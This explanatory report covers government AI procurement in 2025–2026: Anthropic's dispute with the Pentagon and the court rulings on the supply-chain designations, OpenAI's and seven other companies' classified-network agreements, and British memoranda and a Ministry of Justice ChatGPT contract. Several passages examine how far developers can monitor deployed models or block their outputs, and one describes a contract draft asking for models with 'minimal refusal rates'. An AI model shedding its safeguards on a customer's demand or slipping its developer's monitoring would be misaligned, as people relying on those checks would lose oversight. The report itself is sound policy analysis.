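Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what happened next, based on sworn statements and on emails between the two sides.

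In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on use and accept a provision allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. The order left his negotiators little room to compromise.

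Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but he gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the military, the military's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

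At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those, like the Pentagon, that already relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Some civilian agencies cut off access immediately, though the $1 offer had seven months left. GSA suspended Claude on USAi, its AI service for federal agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day.

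Formal designations followed on 3 March under two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military information systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 5 March the department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The department also cancelled its contracts with the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

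### The arguments on each side

The government mainly argues that elected officials and the commanders who answer to them should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. On this view, a supplier that writes its own limits into a contract gains a veto over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael added in an internal memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He objected that the company had questioned the use of its technology in an active operation and had negotiated through the press.

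Anthropic argued that it based the restrictions on what it knew of the model. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and it thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when writing existing laws. It accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* reported that dozens of AI scientists and researchers at OpenAI and Google supported the company in a joint letter to the court.

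The department has a good case for choosing a supplier with fewer conditions, and Anthropic did not contest its right to do so. At the appeal hearing in May, the company's lawyer said that if the model did not meet the government's needs, the government could simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The parties disagreed about whether the government could also punish the company.

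The evidence weakened the government's sabotage argument. Anthropic showed that it had no technical means of accessing a deployed model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The government's remaining claim was that it could not trust the company. Its allegation that Anthropic had interfered in an operation rested on a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, and Amodei had since confirmed that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

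### Two designations, two rulings

On 9 March, Anthropic challenged the designations in two separate courts because they rested on different statutes. The district court in California suspended the first with a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 27 August, it ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and exceeded the powers in section 3252. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, and the court found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of an adversary. The six-month phase-out period that Hegseth had announced was due to end the same day. The ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude again, because the court accepted that the department was free to choose its suppliers.

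On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the challenge. In an order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges wrote that a refusal by Anthropic had prompted the designation. They weighed a "relatively contained risk" of financial harm to one company against court control over how the department obtains AI during an active conflict. The court upheld the designation on 25 September, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had stayed within his powers under the 2018 Act and the Constitution because weighing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility.

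On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The first designation was unlawful, but the second stands unless the full court rehears the case and reverses the decision, or the Supreme Court intervenes.

### What the litigation revealed about the contract terms

Anthropic based its claims on the Constitution and statutes rather than breach of contract, so neither side had much reason to focus on the July 2025 agreement. But the filings show how access worked in practice, which the released contract pages mostly do not.

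Some important terms were in other companies' contracts. The Pentagon reached Claude Gov through partner platforms, and those partners agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. By January 2026 this policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers and allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Michael's memo likewise refers to terms of service in Anthropic's contract with a prime contractor. The full text of the Pentagon's own agreement with Anthropic might therefore not include the rules that governed the model's use.

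Those rules were written commitments that Anthropic could not enforce technically, because it could not see the department's prompts or directly observe how the department used Claude. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not read the scores, and the monitoring could not block a request. This arrangement gave the military customer strong privacy, but it also meant that a breach could go undetected unless someone inside the government reported it.

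The same arrangement limited Anthropic's power to cut the Pentagon off. Once Anthropic had delivered a model, it could not alter the model or shut it down. To update the model, Anthropic would have had to train a replacement, which the department and cloud providers would test before use. The Pentagon was therefore much better protected against a sudden shutdown than customers who use a model over a network, although it would still need Anthropic for newer models and support.

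The filings also contain evidence about the negotiations. Michael said in a sworn declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected officials to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of its two limits. If that account is right, it helps explain why the government spoke of a veto, since a commander could hardly wait for a supplier's approval during an attack. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. On 4 March, a day after the formal designations, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on contract language. The court found this hard to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic as an unacceptable threat.

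### Contract clause or outside power

The public record does not show that the department relied on a termination clause to end the relationship. Trump and Hegseth announced the break on social media, and Hegseth then used statutes that apply regardless of a contract's terms. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, contrasts this with winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. The department may well have cited a clause when it cancelled its contracts, but by then the government had decided to remove Claude and exclude the company.

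The six-month phase-out worked like a notice period for the Pentagon's benefit. Hegseth declared that Anthropic would continue to provide its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help. Amodei had already offered to assist with a transition, so the government did not have to act on the threat. If the government had used the Defense Production Act instead, it would have tried to force Anthropic to keep supplying a product on terms the company had rejected. A contractual right to leave would have given Anthropic little protection against either measure.

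Anthropic also received little formal warning. On 4 March it received notice of an exclusion that took effect immediately. According to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), it did not receive a determination dated 3 March until 19 March, ten days after it had gone to court.

The case shows why a notice period may not protect a foreign government that relies on an American model, because the US government can act against the supplier under laws outside the contract.

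### Disclosure status of the four terms

The official notices, the released pages and the court record cover different parts of these agreements, but much of the wording is still unknown.

| Term | Disclosure status | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Party's summary: official notices give the ceiling and the money first committed | Payment schedules, later spending and the cost of the added work |
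| Data handling | Freedom-of-information release for the exchange of information; court record for Anthropic's lack of access to prompts | Rules on training, retention and ownership, and the other three companies' access to prompts |
| Exclusivity | Party's summary, by implication: the department made four parallel awards | Whether a company may sell its prototype to other customers |
| Termination | Party's summary for the end dates; court record for how the government excluded Anthropic; clause not found in public | Grounds, notice periods and any right of a company to withdraw |

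## The 2026 agreements for classified military networks

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI amended its Pentagon contract to let the military run OpenAI's models on classified networks. The US government broke with Anthropic the same day over Anthropic's limits on military use. OpenAI's full signed contract is still not public, but two partial versions are. OpenAI published several clauses with its own explanation of them, and months later the government released a heavily redacted amendment to The Intercept, which had sued for it.

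### From unclassified to classified use

Until late February, Claude was the only frontier model on the systems the military uses for its most sensitive intelligence and operations, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Rival companies needed new terms to put their models on those systems. A week before the deal, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that classified work would require "a new or modified agreement". Hegseth's January order had already set the Pentagon's main condition, "any lawful use", and ruled out "usage policy constraints", according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office.

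By 23 February xAI had accepted that standard and signed. That day, a source told Axios that OpenAI and the Pentagon were "not close to getting a deal". They reached one four days later, and Altman has since called it "definitely rushed".

### The clauses OpenAI published

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), posted on 28 February, announced three red lines. The military would not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The page also quoted two paragraphs of the contract, whose limits are narrower than the red lines. The quoted text begins by allowing the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", the standard that Anthropic had refused.

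The contract bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This wording forbids nothing where no such rule applies. The clause also cites a 2023 Pentagon directive on testing such systems. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) quoted the directive's central requirement, that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and asked how the department decides what is appropriate. She added that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. The limit therefore depends largely on a policy that the department writes and interprets.

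The surveillance clause changed within days. The first version ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and required intelligence work to comply with several statutes and directives and with the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026), the phrase "private information" did not prevent the use of personal data bought from data brokers. On 2 March OpenAI published two additional sentences. The first bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The second records the department's understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with bought personal data. The parties had not yet formally signed the revision a day later, according to Axios sources cited by SiliconANGLE.

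OpenAI described other protections without quoting the clauses. It said the military would reach the models only through the cloud, so it could not install them on "edge devices", such as the computer aboard a drone. OpenAI would run its own "safety stack" of filters and monitoring, and would update the classifiers that detect prohibited requests. Engineers with security clearances would work alongside government staff, and cleared safety researchers would be "in the loop". The department had also affirmed that the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would not use the service without a new agreement.

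If this account is accurate, OpenAI has far more control over its deployed models than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, where it could not see prompts or block answers. That control lets OpenAI enforce its limits technically, but it also leaves the military more exposed if OpenAI changes or withdraws the service.

### Whether the limits bind

Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, told The Intercept that OpenAI could clear up the matter only by releasing the contract. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* gives several reasons why excerpts were not enough. One is that the published sentences do not define "surveillance", "tracking" or "monitoring". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would consider it surveillance if a model compiled dossiers on private citizens from federal and commercial databases.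 (Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.) A definition elsewhere in the contract could show whether his doubt is justified.

The word "intentionally" drew similar criticism. Intelligence agencies call it "incidental collection" when they gather information about Americans while targeting foreigners, and the government considers this lawful. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI thought the word let the department do largely what it wanted and then claim it was an accident.

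Critics also could not tell which of OpenAI's statements were in the contract. Rozenshtein expected the contract to contain a promise to exclude the NSA. Carson did not believe it did, because such a promise would keep the tools away from intelligence analysts during the war with Iran.

Rozenshtein saw two possible explanations for OpenAI's published limits. The company might have written them for public relations, knowing they did not restrict the department, or it might understand the contract differently from the department. A post by Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, gives some support to the second explanation. Asked whether the Pentagon could obtain or analyse commercially available data at scale, she replied that it had "no legal authority to do this". A declassified intelligence report from 2022 had described the department doing so. A negotiator who shared her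 view would have thought "all lawful purposes" already excluded a practice that the department considers lawful. The sentences added on 2 March address this difference in interpretation, if both sides signed them.

OpenAI replied that critics should not judge the contract language in isolation. It argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, which a cloud-only deployment rules out, and that its classifiers and staff would detect violations. It could also terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. Critics objected that the government could change the rules. OpenAI answered that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits.

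The argument about edge devices is a good one for a drone that has to operate without a connection, but weaker for a model in a data centre that picks targets for people or other machines to strike. The excerpts only partly support the claim about changes in law. They give a date for the weapons directive, but not for the "applicable law" and "Department policy" they also mention. Another clause may fix all of these rules as of February 2026, but OpenAI has not published one.

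Mulligan had promised a fuller explanation of the terms, but on 3 March she told one questioner, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." In July Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) wrote to the AI companies, citing experts who thought nothing in OpenAI's weapons wording "does anything at all to constrain" the Pentagon. In September OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans again told The Intercept that the signed agreement contained all three red lines.

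### Modification P00003

The freedom-of-information release led to a new dispute over which documents were final. The Intercept's request had excluded drafts, and the pages it received included an updated contract, labelled P00003, that expanded OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement. OpenAI's listed obligations to the department included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

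A separate document, signed by both parties and dated 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had agreed that day to an expanded P00003. Together, the two documents suggested that OpenAI had promised the military a model that would rarely refuse a request.

The Justice Department lawyer who represented the Pentagon initially confirmed to The Intercept that the document with this phrase was the final version, signed and executed. Hours later, after The Intercept had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested in an interview that the document might be a draft, though he was unsure what it was or why the department had released it. He promised a full account but later stopped responding. Days later, the lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and that the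 "correct document" would follow, but gave no definite date.

Evans, speaking for OpenAI, said that the department had proposed the language in an earlier draft and agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. He denied that OpenAI had ever accepted such wording. The Pentagon's spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said more narrowly that the phrase did not appear in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI", which would be true even if an earlier version, since replaced, had contained it.

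The explanation that the released text was a draft is plausible. Negotiators may exchange several texts under one modification number, and an official could easily attach the wrong file to a release. OpenAI also said on 28 February that it would not supply models with their "guardrails off", which would be an odd statement if it had signed the opposite three weeks earlier. But both parties had reason to disown the phrase, and neither produced the text that would confirm their account. No corrected version appears to have become public by early December 2026, about three months after the dispute.

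Even as a draft, P00003 is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, though the meaning of "minimal refusal" is less certain. Heidy Khlaaf, the former OpenAI engineer who criticised the companies' risk forecasts, thought it probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could also have a narrower meaning. The consumer version of ChatGPT declines to rank targets for an airstrike, and a military customer might want a model that answers lawful questions like this but still refuses others. The released pages do not specify which requests the model should accept.

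### The redacted February amendment

The government also released the 27 February amendment, which covers the classified networks. It confirms OpenAI's account that the company will embed engineers with the military. They may work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or field. OpenAI presents these engineers as a safeguard. Under the clause, as The Intercept describes it, they help government employees set up and use the system. They may also watch for violations, but the released wording does not give them that job.

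A section headed "System Oversight" could explain who checks compliance, but the government blacked out all of it. The heading is consistent with OpenAI's claim to run its own safety stack, but equally consistent with a clause about the government supervising its contractor. The released xAI and Google papers contain no such section. This is weak evidence that the companies differ, because in September The Intercept was still waiting for xAI's and Google's agreements for classified networks.

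The amendment also has the same heading on testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" as P00003, and the government redacted all the text beneath it in both documents. The public can therefore read the definition in a document that the government calls a draft, but cannot read the corresponding passage in the later amendment, which is needed to check OpenAI's statement that the phrase is gone.

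The February amendment predates the surveillance wording of 2 March, so it cannot show whether that wording is in force. Warren asked Hegseth whether OpenAI's terms on 1 May were the same as those of 28 February.

The P00003 episode shows how hard it is to authenticate a released contract. The agency that held the document released it in response to a request for executed texts. It had no draft marking, and a government lawyer at first confirmed it. Most readers would have accepted it with less evidence. But an official release establishes only that the agency had the document in its files. To know that it was binding, a reader would need signatures attached to that exact text and a list of any later modifications. For the blacked-out passages, the public depends on someone allowed to see the original, such as the judge in the lawsuit.

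### The agreements with other companies

On 1 May the Pentagon announced that it had "entered into agreements" with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Nvidia, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The agreements cover Impact Level 6 networks, which handle secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems. Their stated purpose is "lawful operational use". The announcement includes no contract text, price, data rules or end dates, and its usage figures are for GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform.

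The words "entered into" need qualifying. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that, according to a Pentagon spokesperson, some of the companies were already on contract while others were still finalising details. The Miami Herald also reported that some formal contracts were still to come.

Most of the other detail comes from journalists, who have covered Google's agreement best. According to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, the technology news site The Information first reported in late April that Google had agreed to allow use for "any lawful government purpose" and that the full details were classified. According to the reported text relayed by PYMNTS, the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States without appropriate human oversight. However, Tom's Hardware reported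 that the contract gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions and requires it to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.

These articles all repeat The Information's report, so they count as one source for the wording. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) independently confirmed only the "all lawful use" standard. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised his employer for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". A Google spokesperson answered that the company remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The spokesperson did not address Turner's point about whether the contract enforces that commitment.

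OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms OpenAI received. If the reports are right, Google's terms are different, since Google must change its safety measures on request while OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its own. A foreign government could not assume that the clauses OpenAI published are the Pentagon's standard wording.

Much less is known about the rest. A defence official confirmed to Axios that xAI had signed and accepted the "all lawful use" standard, but the company did not comment. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had agreed to terms similar to Google's. According to The Commercial Dispatch, a person familiar with one agreement, whose company it did not name, described language on human oversight of autonomous missions and on respect for constitutional rights. Reflection, the most obscure of the eight, is an Nvidia-backed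 startup that had not publicly released any model when the Pentagon chose it, as Warren pointed out.

Members of Congress have tried to get the terms directly. In March, Senator Warner's office (2026) sent a letter asking companies which models they had supplied to the Pentagon and at what classification levels. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in July that the Pentagon had given "no details of the breadth or substance of the contracts" beyond the lawful-use standard. She requested the full text of all eight agreements, including any differences between them, by 20 July. Her office also urged the companies to publish their contracts (*Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts*, 2026).

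### Disclosure status of the four terms

The published clauses mostly concern permitted uses, which overlap only slightly with the four terms. OpenAI's surveillance wording, for instance, restricts what the department may do with Americans' data but does not settle whether OpenAI may keep the department's prompts, let OpenAI staff read them, or train on them. These questions matter more here than they did for Claude Gov, because a company needs some way to process requests in order to check them for violations.

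The prices are also unclear. HigherGov lists roughly $2 million for OpenAI's agreement, a total that had not changed a month after the February amendment. Classified use may have cost the department little extra at first, or the department may be paying through another contract. The department did not disclose how much, if anything, it would pay under the eight agreements of 1 May.

The department has been more open about exclusivity, since having several suppliers is part of its case against Anthropic. Breaking Defense reported that Emil Michael said it would be "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" and that the department had sought both proprietary and open-source models. Open-source models also make termination less disruptive, because a military that holds its own copy of a model can keep running it after a dispute with the developer, whereas OpenAI's cloud service depends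 on continued cooperation.

| Term | Disclosure status | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Party's summary for OpenAI's overall agreement; not found in public for the other classified-network agreements | Whether classified use costs extra, and which contract pays for it |
| Data handling | Party's summary for OpenAI's monitoring and its clauses on Americans' data; not found in public for storage, staff access and training | Who can read classified prompts, and whether the 2 March wording is in force |
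| Exclusivity | Party's summary: the Pentagon announced eight suppliers and a policy against dependence on one | Whether any single agreement limits either side's other dealings |
| Termination | Party's summary: OpenAI says it could terminate for a violation; clause not found in public | Notice periods, the government's own rights, and all terms for the other seven companies |

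## The United Kingdom's published memoranda

The British government publishes its memoranda with AI companies in full, which the Pentagon has not done with any of its agreements. Its memorandum with OpenAI, announced on 21 July 2025, is about 500 words long. It is voluntary and contains none of the four terms. The binding terms for the best-documented British use of ChatGPT are in a separate contract between the Ministry of Justice and a reseller, and the ministry redacted large parts of that contract before publishing it.

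### The OpenAI memorandum

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's (DSIT) *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) has four sections. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, signed it for DSIT, and Sam Altman signed it for OpenAI.

Section 1 sets out shared beliefs about the potential of AI and the value of "sovereign AI", the idea that Britain should keep driving research and take part in developing the technology. It places no obligations on either party.

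Section 2, on adoption, comes closest to a promise of access. OpenAI and DSIT "will collaborate to identify opportunities" to use advanced models in government and business. This "may include" projects across departments in areas such as justice, defence and education technology, as well as workshops on AI skills. The section does not specify a model, a number of users or a recipient department.

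Under section 3, OpenAI will help DSIT look for ways to deliver the government's plans for AI infrastructure, and might take part in AI Growth Zones, the areas the government has chosen for new data centres. Section 4 covers technical information. OpenAI already worked with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and the two might set up a new programme to share what they know about capabilities and risks.

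The memorandum ends with a statement that it is "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements" and that it does not affect future procurement decisions.

It would be hard to show that either party had failed to keep this agreement. Sentences that begin "this may include" impose no obligation, and a few meetings would satisfy most of the sentences with "will", which use verbs like "identify" or "collaborate". OpenAI (2025) openly called the contents "non-binding commitments to explore" in its own announcement. The government put its disclaimer in the notes to editors at the end of DSIT's press release, *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*.

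The memorandum sets no price because nobody buys anything under it. It has no rules on data, although it envisages work in justice and defence and an exchange of technical information. It has no end date or notice period, and because it is voluntary, either side can withdraw.

The plainest statement on exclusivity is in a briefing by the Australian Department of Finance, released under Australia's freedom-of-information law. It describes Britain's memorandum with OpenAI as "non-binding, non-exclusive". According to the briefing, Britain remains free to make similar arrangements with other companies. The word "non-exclusive" does not appear in the memorandum itself, but the description is fair because Britain had already signed memoranda with two of OpenAI's competitors.

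### More specific clauses in the other memoranda

The earliest of these, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (February 2025), is no firmer than OpenAI's. Under it, the parties would explore how AI could help people find government information and services online. DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, starting with help for jobseekers. Anthropic presents the project as building on the memorandum, but the memorandum does not set the project's terms.

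The Canadian company Cohere made a clearer promise in June 2025. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025), Cohere "will provide" its latest models and expert support to researchers on two government fellowship programmes. An outsider could check this by asking the fellows. But Cohere did not specify how much they could use the models and support, or for how long, and a fellow who received nothing would have no remedy.

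DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*, published in December 2025, is the most detailed text. Under it, British scientists "will receive priority access" to some of Google DeepMind's scientific tools, including AlphaGenome and the WeatherNext forecasting models, and AISI gets "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. The memorandum does not define "priority", so it is unclear whether AISI would see a model months before release or only ahead of other outside testers.

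This memorandum also has a section of general terms, which OpenAI's lacks. The memorandum lasts 36 months from the last signature. It creates no financial commitments and gives Google DeepMind neither an advantage nor a disadvantage in any competition for government work. The parties must follow data protection law, including the UK GDPR, and may not process personal data between them without a separate data-sharing agreement. The memorandum contains the same statement that it is not legally binding, so Google DeepMind could withdraw before the 36 months end without breaking a contract.

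The government still uses the format. In June 2026 it published the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities*, an agreement with a company known for synthetic voices.

### The Valliance request

About seven months after the OpenAI signing, the consultancy Valliance sent DSIT a freedom-of-information request about the agreement. Valliance asked how soon the public could expect benefits, what problems the government wanted to tackle first and how many projects had got past the experimental stage (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK OpenAI deal yields no trials after seven months*). The department answered that it had "not undertaken any trials under the memorandum of understanding for OpenAI" (UKTN, *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU*).

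Valliance, which calls itself an "AI-native" consultancy, has a commercial interest here. Its co-founder Tarek Nseir used the answer to argue that Britain has plenty of ambition on AI but struggles with delivery, a problem consultancies are paid to fix. The answer is still good evidence because it is the government's own admission.

But this admission covers only trials in one department, so it does not settle whether OpenAI and AISI exchanged information under section 4. It also does not mean that civil servants lacked OpenAI's products. When the memorandum was signed, Consult, a government tool that sorts responses to public consultations, already ran on an OpenAI model. In October 2025, OpenAI's *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI* (2025) announced that 2,500 Ministry of Justice employees would get ChatGPT Enterprise after a successful pilot. OpenAI presented this as building on the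 memorandum.

The memorandum does not define which activities count as happening "under" it, so OpenAI could associate it with a large purchase while DSIT truthfully reported no trials under it.

### The Ministry of Justice contract

The Ministry of Justice's deal with OpenAI is a purchase made through CDW Limited, a technology reseller, but Computer Weekly's *Ministry of Justice’s OpenAI deal paves way to sovereign AI* described it as another memorandum of understanding.

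The official register, Contracts Finder (2025), lists an award to CDW on 25 September 2025 for a "Foundational AI Tool Licence procurement", worth between £1 and £6,753,400. The entry does not mention OpenAI, but two other documents connect the award to ChatGPT. The web address of a commercial database entry, Tussell's *MoJ Foundational AI Tool Licence procurement* (2025), includes the words "open ai chat gpt licences". The contract itself, the Ministry of Justice's *Order Form for Competed Goods and Services*, has a heading for a data protection agreement signed with OpenAI, but the agreement beneath it is blacked out.

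#### Price

At first, the register entry was journalists' only source. City AM's *UK justice ministry adopts ChatGPT to cut red tape* reported a total award of £6.75 million over two years and noted that the ministry had not disclosed the full commercial terms. Tech Policy Press's *Despite Risks, the UK's Justice System Will Be Powered by ChatGPT* repeated the figure.

The order form shows that £6.75 million is a contract ceiling. The ministry agreed to pay £844,175 for 2,500 licences in the first 12 months. It blacked out the price schedule, but simple division gives the average price:

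£844,175 ÷ 2,500 = £337.67 per licence per year, or about £28 a month

The same figure explains the ceiling:

£337.67 × 10,000 licences × 2 years = £6,753,400

The ministry would therefore reach the ceiling only if it had 10,000 licences for the whole of both years. If it kept 2,500 for the first year and moved to 10,000 for the second, it would pay about £4.2 million. The estimate also assumes no discount for buying four times as many licences, though the hidden schedule may contain one.

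When this contract began, a US federal agency of any size could get ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 under the GSA offer. The offer was promotional and has since ended, but it suggests that a government's bargaining position can affect the price far more than the cost of providing the service does.

#### Length and termination

The contract started on 1 October 2025 and runs for 12 months, and the ministry may extend it to a maximum of 24 months. The register's end date of 30 September 2027 assumes the extension, so it does not show whether the ministry kept using ChatGPT after the first year.

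The ministry can end the contract on three months' written notice, but it may not give that notice in the first year. Because the contract lasts 12 months, the ministry can use this right only if it extends. It could then give notice from October 2026 and leave around the start of January 2027. The order form lists no termination sum, the payment that some contracts require from a customer who leaves early.

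A government worried about losing access would care more about the supplier's right to stop the service. In the readable pages, CDW can terminate only the processing of personal data, and only if the ministry insists on instructions that CDW has shown, with a lawyer's opinion, to be unlawful. The order form also incorporates the standard terms of a framework agreement, a standing contract arranged by the purchasing body HealthTrust Europe, and these may give CDW broader rights. The ministry blacked out OpenAI's licence terms, which might also allow OpenAI to suspend users.

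The contract lets the ministry bring claims against CDW, whose delivery duty in the readable text is to send licence keys electronically. The appendix for performance indicators is marked "Not used". If ChatGPT became slow or OpenAI withdrew a model, the ministry would have little basis in the readable text for a complaint against either company.

#### Data handling

The data protocol has much more readable detail, most of it standard wording for any supplier that handles personal data. The supplier may process personal data only on the ministry's documented instructions and for agreed purposes. It may let staff see the data only where strictly necessary, needs written permission before passing the work to another company, and must accept audits. When the contract ends, the supplier must return the data, or delete it and certify the deletion. If the supplier breaks these rules, the ministry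 can suspend the processing, and can terminate that part of the contract if the supplier has not fixed the breach within a month.

These protections are stronger than anything in the memoranda, but they cover only personal data, and a civil servant's prompt about an unannounced policy might contain none. The protocol also leaves the specific purposes, duration and security measures to a table that is unreadable in the published version. The standard wording does not mention training AI models. The agreement with OpenAI may well include a ban on using prompts for training, but the public cannot see that agreement.

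OpenAI itself disclosed that British customers could choose to store their data in the UK from 24 October 2025. The ministry was to be the first to benefit. ITPro's *OpenAI announces UK data residency plans* reported that the option covers conversations in text, image and voice. The contract had started more than three weeks earlier, so OpenAI may have stored the first prompts elsewhere. Storing data in the UK also does not guarantee that the model will process each prompt there.

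### Refused requests and the ChatGPT Plus proposal

No freedom-of-information refusal about the OpenAI negotiations appears to be public. The closest parallel is a request to DSIT for information about ministerial meetings on an £8 billion investment by Amazon Web Services. The department released part of the information and withheld the rest, partly under the commercial exemption and partly under section 36, which protects the effective conduct of public affairs. The regulator, the ICO, upheld DSIT's use of both exemptions in December 2025 in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025). DSIT would probably cite the same two exemptions if asked for notes of Kyle's talks with Altman, although it would have to weigh the public interest afresh.

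Those talks reportedly went well beyond the memorandum. Mitchell (2025), in *Minister discussed £2bn deal to give ChatGPT Plus to all UK residents*, relayed a report that Altman and Kyle had discussed giving the whole country OpenAI's premium consumer service. For about 69 million residents, £2 billion is roughly £29 each, about what the Ministry of Justice pays per user per month. The products differ, but the comparison suggests the price per person would have been very low if the deal had covered a year or more. The proposal remains a press report, and the memorandum, published a month earlier, does not mention it.

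### Flexibility and its cost

The best argument for a non-binding memorandum is that a department should not promise business to a company before others have had a chance to compete. The government can discuss possible uses with OpenAI and then buy through a competition, as the Ministry of Justice did. Loose terms also suit a technology that changes every few months, and they left DSIT free to work with several developers. Redbox, a government tool for summarising and drafting documents, let civil servants choose among models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to ITPro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI*.

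Outsiders cannot fully check the claim of fair competition because the ministry redacted its specification. It is unclear whether companies could offer rival models or whether resellers were competing to supply ChatGPT. According to the order form, a pilot of the winning product was already in place and no further implementation work was needed, which gave ChatGPT a practical advantage over any rival that had not run a pilot.

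Critics object that these agreements lead to announcements more often than results. ITPro noted in July 2025 that none of the companies had yet followed through on the possible infrastructure investments, and the trade body UKAI complained that the government focused too much on big technology companies. Nseir warned that public trust would erode if "flagship partnerships" produced no visible progress. Part of this criticism is unfair, since seven months is a short time in government and the memorandum included no promise of a trial. But ministers presented it as a major partnership, so it is fair to judge it as one.

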